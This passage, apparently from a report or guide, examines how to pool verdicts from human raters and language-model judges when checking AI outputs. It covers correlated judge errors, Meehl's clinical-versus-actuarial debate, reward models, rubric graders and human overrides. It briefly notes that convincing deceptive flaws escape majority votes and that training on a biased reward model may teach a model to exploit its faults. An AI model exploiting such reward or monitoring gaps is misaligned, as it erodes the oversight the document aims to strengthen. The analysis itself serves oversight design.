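Raters can also give probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a program contains a serious fault. The Good Judgment Project, a research team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, studied how to combine such estimates. The team entered a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events.

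A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was hard for individuals to beat. The project improved on it by giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. It also moved the average further from 50%, a step known as extremizing.

Extremizing makes sense when each forecaster has different evidence. Suppose five people start from even odds and each concludes that an event has a 70% chance. If they have all read the same report, the answer should stay at 70%. But if each has seen a separate, independent piece of evidence, the odds multiply. Each person's odds are 7 to 3, and (7/3)⁵ is about 69 to 1, or 98.6%. Real groups fall somewhere in between. One common formula replaces the average p with

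pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

where a is greater than 1. If a = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. The analyst chooses a by checking which value would have worked best on past questions.

Forecasting tournaments allow this because every question eventually has an answer. Someone who pools verdicts on AI outputs may have no record of correct answers, and the right value of a depends on how much evidence the raters share. If five model judges all found the same paragraph convincing, extremizing would raise the panel's pooled confidence without any new evidence to justify it.

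### Nine model judges with two votes

Model judges are cheap enough that a developer could use nine on every output. Kohli tested nine models from seven companies as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label was treated as correct.

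The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Three further tests gave similar results: SNLI, which uses other sentence pairs; AlphaNLI, in which models choose the more plausible of two explanations; and RewardBench, in which they choose the better of two chatbot answers.

| Test | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted if errors were independent | Effective votes |
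|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because nobody can identify the best judge without an answer key. The nine judges' average accuracy on the main test was about 67.5%, so pooling gained 4.5 points over the average judge, much less than it would have if the judges' errors had been independent.

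All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the sentence pairs, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous answer would almost never have been wrong. If a company let outputs skip human review whenever the judges unanimously approved them, about one in eleven of those outputs would be wrong at this rate.

Choosing models from different companies helped very little. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.60, higher than the 0.44 for the two OpenAI models. A panel with only the best model from each company had 1.93 effective votes. When the models were asked to reason step by step before answering, the full panel had 1.94 effective votes, slightly fewer than without the reasoning.

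Weighting the judges differently didn't recover much accuracy either. The Dawid-Skene algorithm lowered accuracy on the main test from 72.0% to 70.7%. Its best result was on AlphaNLI, where it closed about a tenth of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires an answer key, raised accuracy on the main test by only 0.2 points.

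Some of the apparent errors may reflect ambiguity in the pairs. Every model disagreed with the answer key on 51 pairs, but on 22 of these no answer had the support of more than half the people. Ambiguity can't explain the whole result, though. Even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes, and the RewardBench questions have fixed right answers.

### Are people more independent than models?

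Kohli also estimated between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes for human panels on the three language tests, about twice the figure for the models. Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten labels for each item from the hundred that people had given. Drawing nine labels would give a similar range, roughly 3.9 to 5.5.

The larger problem is that the answer key came from the same hundred labels. If most people make the same mistake on an item, it is scored as the correct answer, and the few who avoided it count as wrong. The method therefore can't detect the errors that people share most widely, but it counts every error that the models share and people don't. People may still be more independent than models, but testing this would require questions whose answers don't come from a vote, such as programs with known faults.

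Kohli suggests treating a panel's results with caution if its effective votes are less than half its size. That rule would also raise doubts about the human panels on two of the three tests. The ratio of effective votes to panel size falls as a panel grows, even when the correlation φ stays the same, so φ is better for comparing panels of different sizes.

### Combining physicians and models

The results are more encouraging when the panel includes both people and models. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 2,133 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project and 40,762 lists of diagnoses from physicians. They gave the same cases to five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and combined the lists much as Barnett and colleagues had done. They also weighted the models and the physicians by their performance on a separate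 set of cases.

Four of the five models beat the average physician. All five together beat 85% of the physicians, yet adding a single physician to any one model still improved its results. The most accurate groups contained both physicians and models.

A weaker member could help a group because it makes different errors from the others. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, a single physician named it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model, and a group of five physicians did so in 55% to 65%. When both members of a pair were wrong, a physician and a model were also less likely to favour the same wrong diagnosis than two models were.

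This kind of pooling works better on open-ended questions. Suppose five independent raters each have only a 40% chance of naming the right disease, and no two make the same mistake. The right disease then gets the most votes, or wins a random tie-break, about 71% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, everyone who is wrong gives the same answer, so the majority of five raters with the same 40% accuracy would be right only 32% of the time.

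This may be one reason why panels made up only of models have also done well at diagnosis. In *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), single models put the correct diagnosis in their top five 59.0% of the time on average, compared with 75.3% for groups of three and 78.0% for groups of four. Those figures compare groups with the average model, while Kohli's more pessimistic conclusion rests largely on a comparison with the best one. Most checks of AI output are decisions about whether to approve something, which is closer to Kohli's tests than to an open-ended diagnosis.

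The physicians' contribution may also shrink as models improve. Zöller and colleagues used models from around 2024, and adding physicians helped the best models least. They caution that the improvement they measured is probably an upper limit for real clinics, because the platform selects written cases partly for their teaching value. For much stronger models, the important measurement would be how often a person still catches what the model misses.

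### How many raters, and should they talk?

Three to five raters capture most of the benefit in these studies. Kurvers and colleagues' 2018 study found the largest improvement between one reader and three, and the first five models in Kohli's panel provided 90% of its effective votes. If errors are strongly correlated, money for a sixth rater would be better spent on someone with a different background or on a different kind of check.

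An organisation can also save effort by calling in a third rater only when the first two disagree. The verdicts will be the same as with a majority of three, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. With independent raters who are right 70% of the time, this takes an average of 2.4 readings per output instead of 3. Wolf and colleagues suggest a similar procedure for mammograms, sending disputed ones to a larger group. The drawback is that nobody rechecks an output that the first two raters both misjudged.

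Raters should record their verdicts before they discuss an output. Otherwise, a confident or senior colleague may persuade the others, and the whole group may repeat one person's mistake. Wolf and colleagues argue for leaving out discussion altogether, since combining separate verdicts avoids this pressure and saves time. But their data included no group discussions, and Kurvers and colleagues say they don't know whether discussion or combining separate verdicts would work better on back scans.

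Discussion helps when one rater has found something that the others can check. A programmer who points out the line that causes a crash should be able to convince four colleagues who missed it, but in a majority vote they would have outvoted the programmer. Collecting separate verdicts first and then discussing the disagreements keeps this advantage, and the original verdicts can still be used to measure how correlated the raters' errors are.

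The same order makes sense when one of the raters is a model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those who could consult a language model had a median score of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those who couldn't. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. Consulting a model is therefore quite different from combining two independent answers. The trial didn't test pooling, so it can't show how much that would have helped.

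### Equal or unequal weights

Equal weights are a sensible default. Blanchard and colleagues compared equal weighting with following the most confident or most experienced doctor, and neither alternative did better in any condition. Confidence had no detectable relation to accuracy when the doctors saw actors playing patients, and experienced doctors were, if anything, slightly less accurate than their juniors.

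Measured accuracy is a better basis for weights. If raters err independently and each is equally accurate on right and wrong outputs, the best weight for someone with accuracy p is

log(p / (1 − p)).

Weighting each vote by the natural log of the rater's odds of being right gives 2.20 to a rater who is right 90% of the time and 0.85 to one who is right 70% of the time. The more accurate rater outvotes two of the less accurate ones but not three. Wolf and colleagues used weights of this form and found that they slightly improved on an unweighted quorum.

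The improvement may disappear if the accuracy estimates are poor. For instance, a score of 12 out of 20 is compatible with weights from −0.4 to 1.3, and a negative weight would count the person's approval as a reason to reject. The formula also gives too much influence to a group of accurate raters who share errors, because it treats each rater's judgment as independent evidence.

Differences within one person's answer can be more useful than differences between people. When Barnett and colleagues ignored the order in which people had ranked their diagnoses and took only the group's first choice, the accuracy of groups of nine fell from 70.3% to 62.3%. Asking raters which of their objections matters most takes very little effort and may help in the same way.

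### Flaws that deceive every rater

Pooling works well against slips, such as misreading a line or losing concentration, because different raters slip on different outputs. It works less well against a convincing false citation, which looks the same to every rater. Raters with similar training will probably also rely on the same signs to judge whether the citation is genuine.

Suppose 80% of flawed outputs have ordinary flaws, which each rater catches 75% of the time, and 20% have deceptive flaws, which each rater catches only 10% of the time. Apart from this difference in difficulty, the raters' errors are independent. A majority vote then gives these results:

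| Raters | Ordinary flaws caught | Deceptive flaws caught | All flaws caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 10% | 62% |
| 5 | 90% | 0.9% | 72% |
| 25 | 99.7% | Almost none | 80% |

As a panel grows, its overall accuracy improves, but it gets worse at catching deceptive flaws because the majority outvotes the few people who notice them. If those flaws do the most harm, the larger panel is less safe, and anyone tracking only overall accuracy would miss this.

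Acting on a single flag would help. At least one of five raters would notice a deceptive flaw 41% of the time, and at least one of 25 would do so 93% of the time. This rule would also produce more false alarms, so someone would need to investigate the flagged outputs instead of rejecting them all. If a flaw is invisible to all the raters, no voting rule or weighting can recover it from their verdicts. Finding it takes evidence that doesn't depend on how the output looks to them, such as the result of running the program or looking up the citation.

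## Replacing raters with a formula or a model

For some verdicts, an organisation may be able to replace people with a fixed rule or a model trained to imitate its raters. Psychologists have compared experts with such rules since the 1920s, and the rules have usually done at least as well, though the reasons apply only partly to AI.

### Meehl's question

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether specialists or statistical rules were better at predicting how people would behave, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend after release. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) explains that Meehl limited the comparison to questions with only a few possible outcomes, required that the specialist and the rule receive the same information, and judged them by their average performance over many cases. Meehl thought human expertise was indispensable for open-ended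 questions.

In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl call a prediction clinical if someone reaches it by informal thought, with or without discussion, and mechanical if it comes from a formal procedure such as an equation. An actuarial rule is a mechanical rule built from past cases. A tax office that grants a credit to everyone below a certain income follows a mechanical rule that is not actuarial.

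The earliest study Meehl found was by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who worked with the Illinois parole board in the 1920s. Burgess listed 21 factors, such as age and previous employment, gave each man a point for every favourable one, and predicted success for anyone with at least ten points. He compared this rule with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists:

| Predictor | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting a violation |
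|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's rule | 86% | 51% |

The rule only just matched the better psychiatrist in each column. But it made a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could call a case uncertain.

Later reviews found the same pattern on a larger scale. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) analysed 136 comparisons from research on health and behaviour. By Recht's account, the mechanical method was clearly better (by about five percentage points or more) in 46% of them, about equal to the experts in 48%, and clearly worse in under 6%. A 2006 meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues covered only statistical rules. In its 48 comparisons, the rule did better in 52%, the two were about equal in 38%, and the expert did better in 10%.

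Ties were therefore about as common as clear wins for the rule. Even a tie can save money, because a rule costs almost nothing to apply once it exists.

Some of the differences may also have little to do with skill. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that doctors and rules probably differed because they used different thresholds for a positive diagnosis. A doctor who calls more cases positive will miss fewer sick patients but wrongly diagnose more healthy ones. The same could happen when a developer compares a model judge with human raters. Developers can account for this by setting the model's threshold to match the raters' false-positive rate before comparing how many flaws each misses.

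### Why the rule seldom loses

Recht argues that the scoring method almost determines the result. A rule that uses only certain recorded features has to treat all cases with the same features alike. If the score is an average over cases, the best prediction for each group of matching cases depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group. A specialist who departs from that prediction without extra information can only do worse on average.

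Suppose 100 programs have the same recorded features, and 30 of them contain a fault. Each prediction is the probability that a program contains a fault. Its Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for a fault, 0 for none), and lower is better.

| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| The rule gives every program a 30% chance of a fault | 0.21 |
| A rater gives half of them 10% and half 50%, on an irrelevant impression | 0.25 |
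| A rater gives the same figures, and the two halves really do have fault rates of 10% and 50% | 0.17 |

The rater in the second row does worse than the rule because they draw a meaningless distinction, while the rater in the third row does better because they use something that isn't in the recorded features.

Recht says that statistical rules are more accurate "almost by definition". That is a little too strong, because the proof concerns the best possible rule, which people have to estimate from past cases, perhaps with missing data or badly chosen features. Recht acknowledges these problems and adds that rules go out of date. Medical risk scores stop working well within years but may stay the same for decades. Unlike the proof, the meta-analyses show that the rules people actually built were usually good enough to match the experts.

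### The broken leg

Meehl's best-known example concerns a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. An actuarial table would predict that he will go this Friday, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the table.

Meehl accepted that specialists might be good at noticing such things, but replied that we can count how often they are right when they say a case is different. If they are right less often than the table in those cases, we should stop listening to them, however sure they feel.

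An AI reviewer might have a broken-leg case when a model judge approves a program that depends on an outside service, and the reviewer knows that the service closed last week. A reviewer who only has a bad feeling about the program may also be right, but we can only judge how much weight to give that feeling from a record of how often the reviewer's earlier bad feelings were right.

### Why a model of the judge can beat the judge

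Burgess could build his rule because he knew which men had violated parole. Developers who have no record of outcomes can instead fit a rule to the raters' verdicts, and that rule can be more accurate than the raters.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, worked out when an equation that predicts a person's judgments should be more accurate than the person. He tested this on clinical psychologists who made diagnoses from personality-test profiles, building an equation for each psychologist that predicted that person's diagnoses. The equations were generally more accurate than the psychologists, even when he built them from a small set of cases and compared the two on new cases.

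The explanation is that a rating has a part that follows consistently from the features of the case and a remainder that doesn't. The rule reproduces only the consistent part. If the remainder is pure noise, such as the effect of tiredness, then

correlation of ratings with truth = correlation of ratings with rule × correlation of rule with truth.

A linear rule multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a rater's ratings correlate 0.30 with the truth, and the rule's outputs correlate 0.75 with the ratings. The rule's correlation with the truth is then 0.30 / 0.75, or 0.40. The rule predicts the truth better than the rater does because it always gives the same answer for the same features.

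The calculation changes if the remainder contains some insight. The full equation for this example is

0.30 = 0.75 × (rule's correlation with truth) + 0.66 × (remainder's correlation with truth),

where 0.66 is √(1 − 0.75²). If the remainder correlates 0.11 with the truth, the rule only equals the rater. If it correlates 0.20, the rule's correlation falls to 0.22 and replacing the rater makes the verdicts worse. So a fairly small amount of insight that the rule can't reproduce is enough to reverse Goldberg's result.

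A linear rule's exact weights may matter less than we would expect. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) presents evidence that linear rules can predict numerical outcomes, such as graduate students' grades, better than clinical intuition can, even when the weights are set by intuition, copied from a judge or, as in Burgess's rule, all equal.

A rule fitted to verdicts also copies the judge's consistent mistakes. Bail decisions show both effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained a model to predict whether judges would release a defendant. In simulations, following its predictions led to less crime than the judges' real decisions. But the judges had also given too much weight to the current charge, so they released high-risk people accused of something minor and treated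 low-risk people accused of something serious as dangerous. A model trained on their decisions cannot learn that this is a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model on what defendants did after release, which can correct such mistakes, and estimated that following it could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people.

### Reward models copy ratings

Researchers used outcomes to fit the actuarial rules in Meehl's comparisons, but developers use ratings to fit a reward model. The 136 comparisons are therefore poor evidence that a reward model will beat the raters it learned from. Goldberg's result is more relevant, but it applies only if everything the reward model fails to capture in the ratings is noise.

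Suppose raters, through carelessness, pick a correct answer over an incorrect one only 70% of the time. A reward model that can distinguish the two kinds of answer will learn to score correct answers about 0.85 points higher. It will then rank the correct answer first every time, making it much more accurate than a typical rater.

Suppose two answers are equally good, but one sounds more confident, and raters choose that one 70% of the time. The reward model learns the same 0.85-point difference and ranks the confident answer first every time, even though 30% of the ratings favoured the other. Training then pushes the main model towards confident-sounding answers and may also teach it to exploit other faults in the reward model.

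Collecting more ratings of the same kind makes both effects more reliable. It won't settle disagreements about standards, such as the psychiatrists' dispute over disclaimers, because a reward model blends its raters' standards much as an average does.

The reward model may also have less information than the raters did. If raters run a program before judging it, but the reward model receives only the code, the part of their judgments that the model doesn't reproduce includes knowledge of whether the program works. This is the case in which copying the raters loses accuracy. The developer could avoid much of the loss by also giving the reward model the test results.

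### When the outputs change

A reward model learns from one set of outputs and then scores others, often from a newer version of the main model. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical condition under which a simple rule handles such a change better than a flexible one.

For example, raters might give a modest bonus for citations and another for numbered steps, plus an extra 10 points when an answer has both. A linear rule with one weight for each feature can't represent the extra 10 points, but a flexible model can learn them. Suppose the combination is worth only 3 extra points in the new outputs. The flexible model still adds 10, so it is off by 7, while the linear rule adds nothing and is off by 3. Under Lin and colleagues' assumptions, the flexible model does better only if more than half of such a bonus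 carries over to the new outputs.

This is a proof about a simplified case, not a test of real reward models. It assumes that the linear part of the relationship stays the same, but with AI outputs that part can change too. If a developer trains a model to write longer answers, length may stop being a sign of effort, and a rule that adds points for length will then fail, however simple it is. Checking a rule against fresh expert verdicts after each new version of the main model is more reliable than trusting it because it is simple.

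### Model judges with rubrics

A model judge that gives an answer seven out of ten is mechanical in Meehl's sense, because a computer produces the score. It isn't necessarily actuarial, since the developer may never have fitted its scores to data on how such answers turned out. It may also be inconsistent, as language models can give different scores to the same answer on different runs. The success of actuarial rules against experts therefore gives us little reason to trust a model judge without testing it.

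Rubrics make a model judge more like the rules that Meehl studied. He distinguished collecting information from combining it, and thought that specialists might still have to make the observations. With a detailed rubric, a model judge can make them by answering one narrow question at a time, such as whether a reply tells the user to call an ambulance, and a formula then adds up the points.

OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses this design for 5,000 medical conversations. A group of 262 physicians wrote criteria for what a good reply should include or avoid and attached positive or negative points to each. A language model, GPT-4.1 in the original version, decides whether a reply meets each criterion. The researchers compared its decisions with physicians' decisions on a set of shared criteria. On most of the benchmark's themes, the model matched the physicians' verdicts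 better than the average physician did.

GPT-4.1 is an old model, so a current one may well do better. The result is good evidence that a model can take over checking whether a reply meets a written criterion. The comparison doesn't test the criteria or the points attached to them, so a rule that physicians consistently get wrong would stay in the rubric. Overall agreement with experts can also hide poor performance on rare failures, as with the automatic grader that Kim and colleagues tested on scientific criticisms.

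The physicians chose the points by judgment instead of estimating them from patients' outcomes. Dawes's evidence is somewhat reassuring here, because rules with weights of that kind have often worked well. But adding up points can hide a mistake that should outweigh everything else. A reply might earn 30 points for being clear and thorough and lose 10 for recommending a dangerous dose, which still leaves it with a good score of 20. The developer can fix this by adding a rule that any reply failing a critical criterion fails outright.

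### Keeping a person beside the model

A person who is shown a model's verdict before deciding often does worse than the model alone. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies that found this. Many organisations prefer this arrangement to letting the model decide alone because it seems safer.

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, which include most checking of AI output. Combinations tended to gain when the person was more accurate than the AI and to lose when the AI was more accurate.

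A person who is shown a better judge's verdict has to recognise when to accept it, and that can be as hard as judging the case. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that giving professional radiologists an AI's predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, although giving them the patient's clinical history did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to assign each case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have the radiologist decide with the AI's help.

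Guo and colleagues studied what people fail to learn from a model's prediction. They reanalysed an experiment in which participants estimated the chance that a video was a deepfake, saw a computer model's prediction and could then revise their estimate. A flickering face was the clue that participants used worst on their own and the model used best. Seeing the prediction helped a little, but participants still missed most of the information in this clue that they had missed before. The prediction was only a probability, so it didn't show them that the face mattered. Guo and colleagues suggest adding explanations, but they didn't test this.

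### What happened in courtrooms

American courts have used risk scores for years, so the scores' effects can be studied outside the laboratory. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw a defendant's score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Their error rates for reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see the score.

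Judges' stubbornness may not be the main reason. An analysis of the same trial found that following the score's recommendations alone would have produced more errors than the unaided judges made, particularly harsh decisions about people who wouldn't have reoffended. A rule that outperforms judges in a simulation, like the model Kleinberg and colleagues trained, may be quite different from one a court has bought.

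Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little sign that judges accept whatever a machine recommends, as critics often worry people will. Judges frequently overrode the recommendations, and in one study the scores' influence on sentencing decreased over time. But judges have secure authority and are used to defending their decisions. A contractor paid for each output may be much quicker to agree with a fluent explanation from an AI judge, so an organisation needs to measure its own raters' override rate.

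### Finding the cases where people add something

A person can improve on a model without being more accurate overall, as long as they can distinguish between cases that the model can't.

In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) test experts against models by dividing the cases into groups within which no model of a chosen type can predict the outcome much better than by giving every case the same probability. If the experts' judgments still track the outcome inside a group, the experts must be using information or reasoning that those models lack.

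Suppose a model judge gives 200 programs the same 30% chance of containing a serious fault, and it is right on average, so 60 of them have one. A reviewer who hasn't seen the model's verdict flags 50 of the 200:

| Reviewer's verdict | Programs | Faulty | Fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Approves | 150 | 30 | 20% |

The reviewer's flags carry information even though the reviewer misses half the faults and raises 20 false alarms. Replacing the model's 30% estimate with 60% for the flagged programs and 20% for the others lowers the average squared error from 0.21 to 0.18. If the fault rate had been 30% in both rows, the reviewer's verdict would have added nothing and the company could have left it out for programs of this kind.

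In this method, the final decision comes from a formula that gives the person's verdict as much weight as past cases justify. This avoids asking people to weigh their own opinion against the model's, which the radiologists did badly.

Alur and colleagues found that experts diagnosing a collapsed lung from X-rays didn't beat the algorithms on average, but could improve on them for nearly 30% of patients. The researchers could identify these patients in advance. Human judgment added a good deal even on cases where several models agreed. This is a reason to keep human review even when a panel of model judges is unanimous, especially since the models on such panels tend to make the same errors.

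The main obstacle is that the method needs true outcomes for the cases in each group. An organisation that has only ratings could get true outcomes from a planted-error test, although people may have an advantage on planted errors that they lack on natural ones.

### When to let a person override

We can't decide whether to let a reviewer choose between the model's verdict and their own just by knowing how accurate each is. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (Manski and Sheshinski, 2023) discusses a similar problem in medicine. Doctors often know things about a patient that a treatment guideline ignores, so giving them discretion would be better than mandating the guideline if they always used this knowledge well, but they may not.

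Manski and Sheshinski give limits on how well discretion can do when each treatment either works or fails, and the same arithmetic applies to reviewing an AI model's outputs. If the model is right on 80% of outputs and the reviewer on 70%, a reviewer who chooses case by case which verdict to follow could be right between 50% and 100% of the time. Both extremes assume that the two never make the same mistake. The reviewer reaches 100% by always following the right verdict when they disagree, and 50% by always following the wrong one. Only a record of actual overrides can narrow the range.

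The strongest reason to overrule the model is a specific fact that it didn't have, as with the broken leg. For example, someone may have run the program or looked up the citation. A company can ask reviewers to state such a fact whenever they overrule the model, then count how often each type of reason proves right.

A study of 62 bail judges by Angelova and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe, suggests that the reasons for overrides are worth recording. Some judges did better than the algorithm, and they were less likely to release defendants whose case files mentioned aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which wasn't a particularly good predictor of misconduct. Both groups used facts from outside the algorithm's data, so extra information justifies an override only if it predicts the outcome.

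How often a reviewer has to be right when overriding the model depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose approving a faulty program costs ten times as much as rejecting a sound one. Blocking programs that the model approved then saves money on average if more than one in eleven of them is faulty, while releasing programs that the model rejected saves money only if more than ten in eleven are sound. With those costs, it makes sense to let almost any reviewer block an output, but to require strong evidence before anyone releases one that the model has rejected.

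Overrides are hard to score because some decisions prevent anyone from learning whether they were right. Nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended if released, or whether a rejected program would have failed if used. The company should therefore have specialists examine a random sample of the rejected programs, including those that the reviewer and the model both rejected.

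Reviewers should also judge some outputs without seeing the model's verdict. This provides the independent judgments that Alur and colleagues' test needs, and it may help preserve the reviewers' skill. Recht warns that people who spend too much time deferring to mechanical rules can lose their expertise.

If overrides made for the same reason keep proving right, the developer should add that reason to the model's inputs or the rubric. For example, if a reviewer often rejects programs because they call a discontinued service, a computer can check every program for calls to that service.

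## Training raters with feedback on outcomes

Some professionals improve over a career, while others only become more confident. The difference depends largely on what they find out after each judgment.

### When experience improves judgment

Daniel Kahneman documented errors in intuitive judgment for much of his career, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition often worked. They expected to disagree when they began a joint project, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain cues that reliably go with particular outcomes, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

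Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. Such infections have early signs, and experienced nurses have seen many sick infants and learned what happened to them.

Stock picking fails the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Firefighters may fail the second in a skyscraper whose steel has unexpectedly lost its heat shielding, because they have never had a chance to learn the warning signs in such a building.

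Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that researchers had paid too little attention to the tasks experts perform. According to Kahneman and Klein, Shanteau found real expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts, among others, but poor performance in experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Most of those who performed poorly have to predict human behaviour, and they often wait a long time to learn whether they were right.

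Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Similarly, a programmer may learn which code tends to crash without getting better at spotting security holes, because a crash is obvious and a security hole may go unnoticed for years. A company should therefore measure each rater's record separately for each type of fault.

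A rater's confidence is a poor substitute for that record. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure how well each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain that people often become confident because the information in front of them fits together, even when it is weak and repetitive. A language model's fluent answer can fit together well and still be wrong.

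### Weather forecasters and physicians

Calibration is how closely a rater's stated confidence matches the share of their judgments that prove correct. When a perfectly calibrated rater is 70% confident, they are correct 70% of the time.

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. The US National Weather Service has included the probability of rain in its public forecasts since 1965, so its forecasters state a number and soon see whether it rained. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), Murphy and Winkler concluded from American programmes that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and temperature.

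Physicians judging pneumonia did much worse. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009; first published in 1981) found that doctors at an outpatient clinic overestimated their patients' chances of having the disease. The book *Risk Intelligence*, quoted in The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate*, compares figures for forecasters and doctors from two studies. It rained almost 90% of the time when forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, but only about 15% of patients had pneumonia when doctors gave a 90% chance of it.

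AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says* reports the same problem in a newer survey. Fully qualified American doctors put the chance of pneumonia after a positive X-ray at 95%, when the research literature suggested 46% to 65%. After a negative X-ray, they put it at 50%, compared with 10% to 19% in the literature. Their estimates were closer to the evidence than those of doctors still in training, but still too high.

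The 1981 physicians had some skill. They responded sensibly to how informative different symptoms were, and appeared to account for how common pneumonia was. They may also have stated high probabilities partly out of caution, because missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. Christensen-Szalanski (1984) later complained that summaries of this research made human judgment look hopeless, although the evidence was mixed.

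A clinic could still use physicians who overestimate probabilities if they ranked patients well. It could keep the ranking and correct the numbers, for example by treating "90%" as 15%. An organisation can do the same with a rater's stated confidence once it has enough results to know how often the rater is right at each confidence level.

### Scoring confidence

The Brier score, used earlier to compare raters with a rule, can also measure how accurate a rater's stated confidence is. The outcome is 1 if the rater was right and 0 if they were wrong. The score is still the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for checking weather forecasts.

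Suppose a rater says they are 90% sure of each of 100 verdicts, and 70 are right. Each correct verdict adds 0.1², or 0.01, and each wrong one adds 0.9², or 0.81:

(70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.25.

If the rater had said 70% each time, the score would have been

(70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49) / 100 = 0.21.

The verdicts are the same in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from more accurate confidence. The rater's overconfidence made their probabilities no more useful than answering 50% every time, which would also score 0.25.

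We can separate the two parts of the score. If a rater gives probability p to a set of verdicts and a share q of them prove right, then

Brier score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

In the example this is 0.21 + 0.04. The second term is the penalty for poor calibration, and is zero when p equals q. Raters therefore can't improve their expected score by exaggerating or understating what they believe, so a company could safely base a bonus on the score. For the doctors who said 90% when 15% of the patients had pneumonia, the penalty is 0.56 and the total is 0.69.

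Calibration alone doesn't make someone a good rater. A rater who says 70% about everything can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide which outputs to recheck. The Brier score rewards raters who can separate the outputs they judge well from those they don't.

Both measures need a fair number of judgments. A perfectly calibrated rater who is 90% sure of each of 20 verdicts will get four or more wrong about 13% of the time, so one bad week is weak evidence against a rater.

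### How feedback misleads

People can learn the wrong lesson even from plentiful feedback. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before its symptoms were clear. He did this by feeling patients' tongues, and his predictions kept coming true because he carried the infection from one patient to the next on his hands.

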